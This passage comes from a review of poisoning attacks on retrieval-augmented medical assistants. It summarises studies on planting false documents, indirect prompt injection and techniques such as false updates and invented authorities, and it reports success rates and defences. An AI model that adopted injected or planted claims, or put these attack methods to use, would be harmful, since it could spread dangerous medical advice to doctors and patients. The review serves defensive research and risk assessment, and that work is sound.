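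Real users won't phrase a question exactly as the attacker expected, so the team had GPT-4 reword the questions and searched again. They tested 45 combinations, all on the textbooks. In 32 of them, the planted document still reached the top two at least 80% of the time, and across all 45 the range was 52–98%. The 13 weaker results all came from the medical questions in the MMLU examination benchmark. With MedCPT, for example, success on those questions fell from 78–85% to 52–76%. The team left out MedMCQA and BioASQ, the two sets where the attack had worked least often with Contriever under the original wording, so the reworded results may somewhat overstate the attack's success.

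The study never asked a language model to answer the questions, so these figures don't measure how often answers would be wrong. Four of the five kinds of planted text were also unlikely to cause a wrong medical answer because they had nothing to do with medicine. One example was a passage about what people wear on the Dutch national holiday. The results show that an attacker who knows roughly what a doctor will ask can get almost any text retrieved for the model. They don't show whether the model would then accept a false medical claim.

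### What changes the odds

#### The type of retriever

Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tested 432 combinations of seven features of a RAG system and its knowledge base, using general questions rather than medical ones. BM25, the keyword retriever, was the most vulnerable. Replacing it with an embedding retriever lowered the chance that a planted passage reached the top-k results by 4 percentage points on average, and the rate of wrong answers by 7 points. A graph-based retriever, which follows links between related documents, lowered them by 17 and 14 points.

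The planted passages in this study contained the question and repeated its key terms, which raises a passage's BM25 score. Another kind of attack could produce a different order.

Many systems combine keyword and embedding scores. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that such a hybrid blocked every attempt in one family of attacks, in which the attacker uses the embedding model's calculations to tune the planted text. Text tuned this way may share few words with the question, so its keyword score can be low even when its embedding score is high.

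A passage that contains the question itself scores well on both of a hybrid retriever's measures. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted five such documents per question in two small collections, SciFact (scientific claims) and NFCorpus (nutrition and health). Their hybrid retriever combined BM25 with an older method of representing texts as vectors. At least one planted document reached the top ten for all 300 SciFact questions and for 91% of the 323 NFCorpus questions. So although a hybrid retriever makes some attacks harder, it does not stop the simplest one.

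Zhang and colleagues found that retrievers are easier to exploit when they compare embeddings by plain inner product rather than cosine similarity, especially for an attacker with access to the retriever. They think this is because the inner product also increases with vector length, which gives the attacker a second way to raise the score.

#### The number of passages and copies

A larger k makes a planted passage more likely to be retrieved. Pereira and colleagues found that raising k from two to five increased the chance of this by 9 percentage points. But a larger k can also bring in genuine passages that contradict the planted one. Zou and colleagues found that their attack weakened once k exceeded the five texts they had planted, because the remaining results were genuine. On the same dataset, Zhang and colleagues saw little change as k rose, and most of the extra passages were irrelevant.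 A larger k seems to weaken an attack only if the knowledge base contains more correct passages to retrieve. With 32 passages, the default in Xiong and colleagues' medical toolkit, a single dalvoxine page would be more likely to be retrieved, but many genuine passages might appear alongside it.

Extra copies of a planted document mainly crowd out other evidence. On SciFact, Sung and colleagues found that a single planted document reached the top ten every time. Planting five instead of one lowered the share of questions with any relevant genuine document in the top ten from 65% to 55%.

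Copies in different databases have a similar effect. Pereira and colleagues gave some of their systems a second database with the same genuine documents. When only one database contained planted passages, those passages ranked lower and the assistant gave fewer wrong answers. Planting them in both databases cancelled most of that benefit. A hospital that searches both its guideline library and a vendor's feed would gain little protection if the old dalvoxine edition were in both.

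#### Competition from correct sources

Adding correct texts to the knowledge base reduced attack success the most. Zhang and colleagues made two larger versions of each of five standard datasets by adding texts that contained the right answers. In the original Natural Questions data, a typical question retrieved only one correct text. The PoisonedRAG attack produced the wrong answer to 62% of questions in the original version, 11% in the medium version and 3% in the large one. The share of planted texts that reached the top five results fell from 96% to 48% and then 19%, so the correct texts were pushing planted texts out of the results as well as outweighing them in the answer. The most resilient of the benchmark's 13 attacks still succeeded on 20% of questions in the large version.

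This matters in medicine because the amount of correct text varies widely by subject. The benchmark suggests that a false dose for a common painkiller would compete with many correct texts, while a false version of a hospital's own protocol would compete with almost none. This doesn't mean a hospital should load everything it can find, because the extra texts in the benchmark were correct by design. Extra copies of a replaced guideline would make incorrect advice more likely to be retrieved.

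#### Splitting, rewriting and reranking

Most laboratory attacks put a short planted text into the knowledge base whole. Real systems first split documents into passages, and a split may fall in the middle of the planted text. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Confundo* that earlier attacks lost much of their effect when documents were split. The two conditions in PoisonedRAG help explain why. If a split separates the words that match the question from the false answer, the retriever may select only the passage with the matching words, which is harmless without the false answer.

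Pereira and colleagues, by contrast, found that it made little difference whether passages were 512 or 768 tokens long. The two results are compatible because a planted paragraph will usually fit within either length, while Hu and colleagues used passages of 128 tokens, or about 100 words.

Hu and colleagues then built an attack for these conditions. With one planted text per question and three retrieved passages, it made the assistant give the attacker's chosen wrong answer to 88% of questions about the Harry Potter books, compared with 54% for the best earlier attack. They also planted text on a web page and hid it from human visitors. After a program collected the page, the assistant could answer only 2 of 40 questions it had previously answered correctly from that page. Someone who checks a page in a browser before approving it for the knowledge base could therefore miss text that the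 software will load.

Some systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, trained rerankers on unpoisoned text. Before scoring, they attached the question to every candidate, so a planted passage gained no advantage from containing the question. The rate of wrong answers from the PoisonedRAG attack fell from 72.6% to 34.8% with one reranker and 31.6% with another. Accuracy without any attack also improved, so a hospital might want a reranker even if it weren't worried about poisoning.

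Rerankers provide only partial protection. Yang and colleagues later developed an attack that still works against them with a single planted document. When Hu and colleagues tested a standard reranker against their own attack, the attack's success rate fell only from 88% to 78%.

### Does the attacker need to know the question?

Almost all of these attacks start from a list of questions that the researchers then put to the assistant. *MIRAGE* (2025) argues that real attackers have no such list, so earlier attacks that rely on known questions, including PoisonedRAG, are of limited practical use. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), a study of health questions, spam filters can also easily detect questions copied into a planted document.

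Tests with reworded questions support the objection to different degrees. In the original PoisonedRAG paper, rewording reduced the attack's success on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%. In the more realistic setup of Hu and colleagues, earlier attacks lost 40–50% of their effect, while the attack designed for such conditions lost only 7%. The drop may be smaller in the original paper because it planted five texts for five retrieval places, so the attack could still work if some of them matched the question poorly. Some conversational assistants also rewrite each question in light of what the user said before, and Zhang and colleagues found that attacks were less effective against a system of this kind.

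Still, an attacker may not need the whole question. Sung and colleagues gave the attacker only a few randomly chosen meaningful words from each of 162 long SciFact questions. With two words, about a fifth of the total, a planted document reached the top ten for 39.5% of the questions, and with four words, for 89.5%. These figures cover only retrieval, with five planted documents per question and a collection of just 5,183 documents. In a collection of millions, many more genuine passages would contain the same few words.

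Other researchers have tried to design attacks that don't rely on knowing users' questions. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) describes passages that an attacker builds around a concept. These passages rose towards the top of the results for questions about that concept that the attack had not used, including less typical ones. The attack in *MIRAGE* requires no prior knowledge of users' questions and no access to the system's models.

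Xian and colleagues argue that medical questions are easy to anticipate because they follow standard patterns. To support this, they had GPT-4 write 100 questions that doctors might commonly ask, and planted documents ranked in the top two results about 92% of the time. But they built the planted documents from those same questions, so the test doesn't show that an attacker could have guessed the questions.

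Their argument is still plausible for simple questions. A doctor who wants the maximum dose of dalvoxine has to name the drug and will probably use the words "maximum" or "dose", which an attacker can predict without a list. The attacker is much less likely to predict a question about a 71-year-old with kidney disease, four other medicines and a new rash. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt the highest laboratory figures, particularly for complicated cases, but it offers little reassurance about short factual questions on subjects with few sources. For those, a false page may not need to include a copied question, because any page about the drug's dose will contain the words the doctor types.

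## What models do with false medical evidence

A false passage that reaches the top-k does harm only if the model repeats it. In the dalvoxine case, the model's context now includes the page giving 80 mg, but the model may also have learned a dose in training. When a passage contradicts this parametric knowledge, the answer depends on which of the two the model uses.

### When a passage contradicts what the model learned

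A model trained before the committee halved the dose limit learned 80 mg, so it should follow a passage from the current guideline, which gives 40 mg. A newer model that learned 40 mg should ignore the planted page. In both cases, a well-written passage contradicts the dose the model learned, and the model often has no other information to help it choose between them. Always following the passage or always relying on training would therefore get one of the two cases wrong.

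Developers instruct models to answer from the supplied sources and cite them, so a model that gives 80 mg after reading the planted page is following its developer's instructions.

Parametric knowledge may also be weakest on drugs' safety limits, such as contraindications, which are the facts that matter most here. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) found that general prose mentions a drug's benefits about twice as often as its safety limits. Language models show the same imbalance, although official US drug labels do not. If a model saw few mentions of a drug's limits in training, it probably has little knowledge that would contradict a false claim about them.

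Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, measured how often passages overturn correct answers. The measure counts only questions that a model answers correctly without retrieval:

override rate = questions right without retrieval but wrong with it / questions right without retrieval

The test used two models from 2024 and 100 general-knowledge questions, some about health. Without retrieval, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 49. Each model then received three passages per question, either from Wikipedia or written by a language model to contradict the right answer. The models were told to choose the most reliable information if passages conflicted.

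| Passages supplied | Override rate, GPT-4o | Override rate, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three from Wikipedia | 38% | 42% |
| Two from Wikipedia, one false | 42% | 48% |
| One from Wikipedia, two false | 46% | 58% |
| Three false | 57% | 56% |

Three false passages overturned 42 of GPT-4o's 74 correct answers, but three Wikipedia passages overturned 28. The Wikipedia passages were chosen by keyword search and cut to their first few sentences, and nobody checked that they still contained the answer, so many were probably just unhelpful. The expert evaluation by Kim and colleagues also found that irrelevant passages can make medical answers worse.

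The wrong answers differed in tone, however. Yigit-Sert rated each answer's confidence from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive). Wrong answers based on three false passages scored about 1.6 points higher than those based on Wikipedia. Since the scale ends at 2, the Wikipedia-based wrong answers must have averaged about 0.4 or less, so most of them were hesitant. With false passages, the models stated the error flatly. For example, one answer changed the number of neurons in the human brain from 86 billion to 97 billion without hedging. A doctor is more likely to double-check a hesitant answer about dalvoxine than a flat statement that the limit is 80 mg.

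### One document and one health question

The most detailed test on health questions is *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, by Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues. They gave each model a document directly, without retrieval, so the results show only how the model responds to the document.

The questions came from the 2020 and 2021 health misinformation tracks of TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems. Each question asks whether a treatment works. The 2020 set is about COVID-19, and the 2021 set covers general health, including duct tape for warts and zinc supplements in pregnancy. Human assessors had already graded real news articles and web pages for correctness, credibility and usefulness. A "helpful" document agrees with the medical consensus and a "harmful" one contradicts it. The researchers kept the 22 questions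 from 2020 and 27 from 2021 that had at least one document of each kind, with up to ten of each per question.

They added six kinds of false document that a language model had generated for an earlier study. The first two were harmful documents, one rewritten in a different style and the other paraphrased. The third was a helpful document with its facts inverted. For the fourth and fifth, the model imitated examples of harmful documents, either on the same question or on other questions. For the sixth, it was given only the question and the wrong answer to support. The documents were designed to outrank good ones in a search, and were not tuned to the models that would later answer from them.

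The researchers asked each question in three versions. The first was the original, neutral question, the second added an assumption that agreed with the evidence, and the third added one that contradicted it. For a treatment that doesn't work, the user might express doubt about it in the second version, and in the third say that a doctor had recommended it and ask how it works.

Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether each answer presented the treatment as effective, and the researchers compared that judgment with the established answer. As a check, GPT-4o-mini judged the same answers, and the two models agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90 for 2020 and 0.82 for 2021, where 1 is perfect agreement). No human graded the answers. The method also measures only an answer's overall position, so an answer could count as correct and still contain a dangerous detail.

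Amirshahi and colleagues tested six models, released between April 2024 (Llama 3 8B) and August 2025 (GPT-5). The table shows how often the two newest answered neutral questions correctly.

| Document supplied | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Helpful | 98.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
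| Harmful | 37.7% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
| Harmful, rewritten | 60.7% | 55.9% | 86.0% | 90.7% |
| Harmful, paraphrased | 62.9% | 57.7% | 83.4% | 85.5% |
| Helpful, with facts inverted | 34.5% | 37.1% | 78.8% | 82.9% |
| Modelled on harmful documents about other questions | 20.5% | 25.3% | 59.6% | 73.6% |
| Modelled on harmful documents about the same question | 6.1% | 6.5% | 39.9% | 59.1% |
| Written from scratch | 4.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 31.1% |

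On general health questions, a single harmful web page lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 51 percentage points and GPT-5's by 38. The four other models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Phi-4, Llama 3 8B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) scored between 34% and 38% with a harmful page. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions would score about 50%, so scores this low suggest that the page led the models to adopt its claims and didn't merely confuse them, unless many of the answers took no clear position.

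The figures without a document are imprecise because they come from one answer to each of 27 questions, of which GPT-4.1 got 24 right and GPT-5 got 22. The figures with documents come from 175 to 229 answers, with up to ten answers per question. The published margin of error, about seven points either way for harmful documents, is calculated as if these answers were independent, so it is too narrow. Even so, a fall of 51 points is far too large to be due to sampling error.

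#### Which false documents worked

Documents written from scratch misled the models most. With them, every model answered less than 5% of neutral general health questions correctly. Amirshahi and colleagues think this is because the generator could address the question directly, in fluent and confident prose, while rewrites were tied to the awkward text of an existing page. That can't be the whole explanation, because the original harmful pages misled the models more than their rewrites did. Perhaps the language model that rewrote them toned down the false claims. The mix of questions also differs slightly between the two groups of documents.

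*AI models can spread false medical advice as fact* (Pye, 2026) describes another study in which models regularly passed on fabricated recommendations written in medical language as fact. An attacker can adopt a clinical tone without effort, and the planted dalvoxine page would have one.

#### Why COVID-19 was different

The models resisted false documents about COVID-19 much better than those about general health. Better knowledge of the subject may partly explain this for four of the models, which answered 86% to 95% of the neutral COVID-19 questions correctly without a document, compared with 63% to 82% on general health. It explains little for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which scored similarly on both sets without a document. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained models specifically to resist misinformation about the pandemic. The source documents also differed, with news articles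 used for COVID-19 and web pages for general health. But GPT-4.1 also did better on COVID-19 when the false documents were written from scratch, without a source page (19% correct compared with 4%). The researchers' explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and the two sets contain only 49 questions in total.

If they are right, a hospital can't use an assistant's answers on famous controversies to judge its resistance to false evidence. Dalvoxine would be more like duct tape for warts, a subject no developer has prepared the model for.

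#### How the user asks

Without any document, GPT-4.1 answered 24 of the 27 neutral questions correctly, but only 18 when the user assumed the wrong answer. A helpful document corrected most of these errors, bringing GPT-4.1 to 93.0% and GPT-5 to 98.7% on the same misleading questions. With a harmful document, GPT-4.1 scored 50.9% when the user's assumption was right and 32.6% when it was wrong. With documents written from scratch, GPT-4.1's accuracy was below 5% however the question was worded.

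Amirshahi and colleagues report that this ranking of the three versions was the same across all models and datasets, but their tables contain exceptions. For example, with rewritten documents on general health, Claude 3.5 Haiku did slightly better when the user's assumption was wrong.

A doctor who half-remembers the old limit might ask the assistant to confirm that patients can take 80 mg of dalvoxine. This question contains the same error as the planted page and may help the retriever find that page.

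### How far good evidence protects

A real assistant usually retrieves several passages, so the planted page might appear next to the current guideline. Amirshahi and colleagues studied such mixtures only with GPT-4.1.

They first paired one helpful document with one false one. On general health questions where the user's assumption was right, GPT-4.1 answered 1.7% correctly when its only source was a false document written from scratch. Adding a helpful document raised this to 39.1% when the helpful document came first and 45.0% when it came second. With false documents modelled on harmful ones about the same question, accuracy rose from 7.4% to 41.1% and 48.8%, respectively. On COVID-19 questions, it rose from about 55% to 68.3% and 76.7%.

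The researchers conclude that the order of the documents hardly matters, since the margins of error mostly overlap. But in all three comparisons, GPT-4.1 did six to eight points better when the helpful document came second. Most of the models in Gracia's test of corrected legal texts also favoured the second of two versions. Order may have a real effect, but it is small compared with the effect of adding the helpful document.

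These results are less reassuring than the study's abstract, which says that robustness "can be preserved" when helpful evidence is also present. GPT-4.1 answered 92.5% of the same questions correctly with no documents, but only about half that with one good document and one bad one.

The team then gave GPT-4.1 sets of ten passages, with either eight helpful and two false or two helpful and eight false. When eight were helpful, accuracy was usually 100% for neutral questions and for those with a correct assumption. When eight were false, accuracy on general health questions fell to 4.3% with documents written from scratch and 26.0% with inverted facts, even when the user's assumption was correct. Accuracy on COVID-19 questions was again higher, at 93.8% with rewritten documents and 25.0% with those written from scratch.

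GPT-4.1's answers followed the majority of the passages. The majority always came first, so the design can't fully separate the effect of number from that of position. But order made little difference in the pairs, so number probably matters more. For dalvoxine, four copies of the old edition could therefore outweigh one copy of the current guideline, even though the four copies are the same document and should count as one source.

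In a third test, the team pooled all the documents for each question, split them into passages and had a reranker choose the best ten. On general health, false generated passages made up 94% of those chosen, and GPT-4.1 answered only 13.0% of the neutral questions correctly. The study presents this test as close to ordinary retrieval, but a real medical collection would have far fewer false documents. Generated documents already made up about 77% of the pool, with six for every helpful one, and the reranker raised their share to 94%. The test was also small. Its percentages fit a total of 23 questions, in which case 13.0% would be three correct answers.

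### False evidence in exam questions

Zhang, Zeng and Xin published a larger benchmark in *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (October 2026). They started from multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams and had a language model, Kimi-k2.5, write false material to support a particular wrong option.

The main set, Med-Adv, contains 2,400 false evidence passages in four families. The first presents outdated guidance as current, the second steers the reader towards a disease that resembles the right diagnosis, the third reverses what is safe or unsafe for a patient, and the fourth selects facts that favour a wrong option. A second set, Reflection-Adv, contains 1,503 false chains of reasoning, given to the model as earlier work on the same question. Some reach a wrong answer through plausible steps, some settle on a diagnosis too early, and some start near the right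 answer but then reason away from it. Two smaller sets apply the same methods to harder questions.

#### Filtering and audit

Each item had to pass automatic checks of its structure and clinical terms. A model then checked that the error was plausible and not obvious. Finally, at least two of three further model judgements had to agree that the item was "subtle but wrong". Because of this selection, the benchmark is a hard test, and its results don't describe how models handle a typical false passage from the web.

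One medically trained reviewer, who had no part in building the benchmark, then audited 196 items. The reviewer scored each item from 0 to 2 on whether it was medically plausible, whether its error was hard to spot, and whether it supported a wrong answer. Of the 196 items, 93.9% scored at least 1 on all three criteria, but only 33.2% scored 2 on all three.

The audit was only partly blind. The reviewer didn't see the judges' votes or any model's answers, but did see the correct option and, where there was one, the wrong option that the item was meant to support. The reviewer identified the intended wrong option in all 128 cases where one was defined, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the reviewer had been shown that option. The reviewer also found that 13 items supported the correct answer and, in a separate count, that 13 items contained advice that would be dangerous to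 follow.

The scores varied greatly between families. Of the 28 audited passages that reversed a contraindication, 93% got full marks. None of the 28 outdated-guideline passages did, because the reviewer never rated their errors as fully hidden. The automatic checks required evidence of an outdated year where applicable, which may have given these passages away. The old dalvoxine paragraph has no date, so it would be harder to spot than the benchmark's versions.

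#### What the false passages did

Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 33.3% when a model simply used the false evidence. False reasoning lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 59.1%. Zhang, Zeng and Xin don't name the model that produced these figures.

The main experiments used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, accessed in June 2026, with its visible reasoning switched off. Its instructions said that retrieved evidence might be irrelevant, conflicting, outdated or unsafe, and that it should use the evidence only if it directly supported an answer. Even so, its accuracy on the Med-Adv test questions fell from 86.4% without any evidence to 54.7% with the false passages. On the harder questions, it fell from 72.9% to 34.1%. The warning may have helped, since 54.7% is well above the 33.3% in the other test, but the two tests may have used different models.

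DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better when the researchers had it write down what it knew before it saw the passage and then compare the two. This procedure, adapted from an earlier method called Astute RAG, raised its accuracy on Med-Adv to 91.1%, higher than with no evidence at all, so the model could still find the right answer after seeing false passages. But on PubMedQA, a set of research questions that came with genuine abstracts, the same procedure scored 54.8%, compared with 69.7% for ordinary retrieval. Making a model more likely to reject false passages can also make it reject true ones that it needs.

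The figures allow a rough estimate of when retrieval is worth the risk. Let p be the share of questions for which the evidence is poisoned. Retrieval improves overall accuracy as long as

(1 − p) × gain from genuine evidence > p × loss from false evidence

or, rearranged,

p < gain / (gain + loss)

With the false passages in Med-Adv, the loss was 31.7 points. On PubMedQA, genuine evidence gained 21.6 points over answering from memory, so retrieval would pay off until about 40% of questions met false evidence. On ordinary licensing-exam questions the gain was only 1.3 points, and the limit would be about 4%. The second figure is shaky because a gain that small could be chance. But the contrast fits the earlier tests of medical RAG, in which strong models gained little from retrieval on exam questions. (Zhang, Zeng and Xin propose a controller that decides separately for each question whether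 to use the evidence.)

### A wrong option is not a harmed patient

The two studies found similar falls, from 88.9% to 37.7% for GPT-4.1 and from 85.7% to 33.3% in the exam benchmark. The similarity is partly a coincidence because the tests differ in almost every way.

| | Amirshahi and colleagues | Zhang, Zeng and Xin |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 49 on whether a treatment works | Thousands of items based on exam questions |
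| False material | Real pages and generated documents | Generated passages and reasoning |
| Selection | Human grades for the real pages | Model judges, with an audit of 196 items |
| Answer | Free text | A choice between options |
| Conflicting evidence | Tested in several mixtures | One passage or chain per question |
| Newest model | GPT-5, August 2025 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, accessed June 2026 |

The first study is better evidence about ordinary misinformation, because people wrote the harmful pages and the researchers tested good evidence alongside them. The second covers far more clinical situations, but its researchers chose false passages for their subtlety and gave the model no genuine passage to contradict them. Together, the studies make it unlikely that the effect comes from one type of question or scoring method.

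Zhang, Zeng and Xin also checked whether the answer options caused the problem. They hid the options in a sample of 504 questions and scored the 282 for which every method gave an answer that could be matched to an option. With the supplied evidence, DeepSeek-V4-Pro still got only 23.8% right in its worst set, while its lowest score without evidence was 60.6%.

Neither study measured harm to patients. A multiple-choice test counts all wrong answers equally, even if one would mean a slightly less effective antibiotic and another a fatal overdose. Such a test also can't detect when a model picks the right drug but leaves out a vital warning. In a clinic, a wrong answer might not harm the patient, because the doctor may know the correct dose or the pharmacy's software may block the prescription.

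NOHARM, a framework that PPC Land reported on in January 2026, rates how much harm each recommended or omitted action could do in 100 clinical cases. Most of the total harm came from actions the models left out. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* would miss these omissions because it scores only whether an answer takes the correct position.

People can also misuse a good answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised study in Nature Medicine with 1,298 participants, used ten medical scenarios to test whether a language model helped people identify the condition and decide what to do. It started from the premise that a model with nearly perfect exam scores may not perform accurately in real use. A similar trial with a poisoned knowledge base would show how many false answers users catch, although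 it would have to use invented patients for ethical reasons.

### A labelled advertisement

Like false claims, accurate but one-sided text can change a model's answer, according to *Ad-verse Effects*, a study that Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues published in The Lancet Digital Health on 11 November 2026. Shryock (2026) reports in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* that the researchers gave 12 models 33 physician-written clinical cases, with and without a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement just before the case. The patient details and treatment options stayed the same. Across 258,559 answers, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% with it.

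*ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French article on the medical site iamedicale, adds that the models were the February 2026 versions and chose between four drugs in the main experiment. The advertisements described the product but did not ask the model to recommend it. In four combinations of model and case, the model went from never choosing the advertised drug to always choosing it.

The size of the shift varied widely between companies. All three Gemini models shifted by more than 20 points and OpenAI's models by 3 to 18, while the three most advanced Claude models (Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) showed no clear effect. Language models are therefore not inevitably susceptible to advertising, though the study doesn't explain why some were more susceptible than others.

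Most of the shifts were between treatments that were all clinically appropriate. The advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs. This differs from the dalvoxine case, in which one answer is right and the other is dangerous. When several drugs are reasonable, the model's knowledge gives it little reason to reject the advertised one, so a small influence can change its recommendation. That influence is also harder to detect, because a reviewer who checks each answer against the guidelines will find nothing wrong. Only 29.9% of the written explanations the team examined mentioned the advertisement. Answers that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of its selling points, compared with 19.4% in other answers.

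The label "advertisement" did not remove the effect, although labels worked well in Thelwall's earlier test with retracted papers and Gracia's with corrected laws. This is probably because a retraction notice or correction identifies which text to reject, while an advertising label indicates only that someone paid for the text. A knowledge base that labels passages "sponsored" may need separate instructions on how to treat those passages.

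The researchers put the advertisement directly in the question and asked only one question per conversation, so they did not test retrieval. But a drug company's web page contains much the same text, and a model that searches the web would receive it in a similar way. The study also did not measure whether the answers changed any prescriptions.

Outside medicine, *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested sponsored recommendations in twelve models and found that a short added request from the user removed the effect of sponsorship in all of them, except when the sponsored products were harmful.

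## Documents written to persuade or instruct the model

The advertisements in *Ad-verse Effects* changed models' answers even though drug companies wrote them for people. An attacker can write for the model itself. To meet PoisonedRAG's generation condition, the planted text has to determine the answer even when other passages or the model's parametric knowledge contradict it. The dalvoxine page could present 80 mg as a fact or instruct the model to recommend it. Security researchers call such an instruction, placed in content the model will retrieve, an indirect prompt injection.

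### False evidence and hidden commands

Injection works because the model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages as one stretch of text, and can follow part of a passage as if it were an instruction. False evidence can mislead the model even if it follows no instructions in the passages, because it is supposed to base its answers on them.

Most defences look for commands or try to stop the model from obeying them, and some work well. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), a study of planted text in digital investigations, cites a way of marking untrusted text that cut attack success from over 50% to below 2%. The study also explains why such defences miss false claims. The detector DataSentinel, for example, gives a model a test instruction together with the suspect text, and flags the text if it makes the model fail to follow the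 instruction. A page that merely gives the wrong dose of dalvoxine doesn't stop the model from following the instruction, so DataSentinel doesn't flag it.

In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) tested a small detector that reads the question and the retrieved text together. On a test set produced in the same way as its training data, it caught 99.4% of the malicious items and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the harmless ones. However, it caught almost none of PoisonedRAG's false statements.

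Some web pages already contain instructions aimed at language models. Rai cites a survey of 1.2 billion web addresses that confirmed about 15,300 injected instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display.

### How one document can be enough

PoisonedRAG planted five texts per question in its main test. Several newer attacks plant only one and rely more on its argument. A plain false statement conflicts with what the model learned in training and doesn't explain why. The newer attacks add an explanation that favours the false answer. AuthChain attributes that answer to invented experts or institutions, and CorruptRAG presents the true answer as out of date. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) names the true answer and rejects it as a mistake. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines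 these ideas in a false update that uses invented events to explain the change and invented authorities to confirm it.

Zhurekbay and colleagues' passages worked better when they named the true answer and denied it, even though naming it could make the model more likely to give that answer. Removing the denial lowered the success rate by an average of 17 percentage points across four models and three datasets.

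A model can check a denial against its parametric knowledge, but it can't check a claimed update this way because the change might have happened after its training ended. The genuine dalvoxine guideline also replaces an earlier limit with a new one, so the model can't tell a false update from a real one by its form.

Lu and colleagues tested their attack on 100 questions from each of three general datasets (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO) with four small models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The models gave the attacker's answer to 61–91% of the questions, depending on the dataset and model, compared with 22–46% when the attack was a single plain statement in the style of PoisonedRAG.

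These collections were tiny, however. The one for Natural Questions held at most 127 genuine passages alongside 100 planted ones, so the planted documents were very easy to retrieve. MS-MARCO was a harder test, with 9,139 genuine passages. A planted document reached the top five for only 66% of the questions, but the attack still succeeded on 61–63%, so it must have worked nearly every time the retriever selected a planted document. All these figures come from single runs.

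### The strongest attack depends on the model

Zhurekbay and colleagues compared five attacks on eight models, again with 100 questions from each of the same three datasets. They used only questions that the assistant answered correctly without an attack, planted one document per question and gave the model five passages. These are the success rates on Natural Questions:

| Model | Plain false claim | Invented authority (AuthChain) | Truth outdated (CorruptRAG) | Truth denied (DenialRAG) | Direct injection |
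|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 87% | 77% | 89% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 83% | 66% | 88% | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 73% | 79% | 84% | 86% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50% | 65% | 83% | 79% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 51% | 44% | 55% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 60% | 82% | 69% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 38% | 76% | 44% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49% | 48% | 60% | 60% | 34% |

On all three datasets, denial worked best against Mistral 7B, direct injection against GPT-5.2, and the claim of outdatedness against GPT-5.5. A hospital could therefore badly underestimate the risk if it tested its assistant with only one of these attacks, and it would need to repeat the tests after changing the model.

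All five attacks were weaker on average against the four larger or newer models. DenialRAG fell from 83.5% to 53.2%, but CorruptRAG fell only from 76.5% to 64.7%. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that stronger models can check a denial against what they know, but have more trouble checking a claim that the facts have changed. The results for GPT-5.5 fit this explanation, although the study didn't test it directly.

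The success rates may be somewhat too high because an attack counted as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the response, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. *PURPOSE* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter measure, which required the response to support only the wrong answer. Its success rates with GPT-5.2 and a single plain false claim were 4 to 10 points lower on the three datasets, though the questions were not all the same.

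Adding genuine passages gave little protection. DenialRAG still succeeded on 83–93% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset with Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B when the planted passage was one of 20. Most of the extra passages were probably irrelevant, as they were when Zhang and colleagues retrieved more passages on the same dataset.

Defences also worked better against some attacks than others. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, sceptical instructions in the prompt cut the success rate of direct injection from 86% to 25%, but that of DenialRAG only from 84% to 46%. Removing passages that conflict with other evidence or the model's knowledge worked better against DenialRAG, cutting its success rate to 48%, than against direct injection, which still succeeded 75% of the time.

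Wang and colleagues tested false updates against methods designed to resolve such conflicts, including Astute RAG, which had protected DeepSeek-V4-Pro from false evidence in exam questions. When the older DeepSeek-V3.2 used Astute RAG, a plain false claim led it to accept the wrong answer, at least as a possibility, for 11% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset, while a false update did so for 61%. With GPT-5.2, the figure for false updates was only 11%. An assistant that resists contradictory passages may therefore still accept false updates, although some models resist both.

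### A claim spread over several documents

An attacker with access to more than one document can make each one look less suspicious. In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) spread each false claim over five short documents. Most of the text in each document is harmless, and the rest gives the claim some support. A consistent pattern reaches the model only when the retriever selects several of these documents together.

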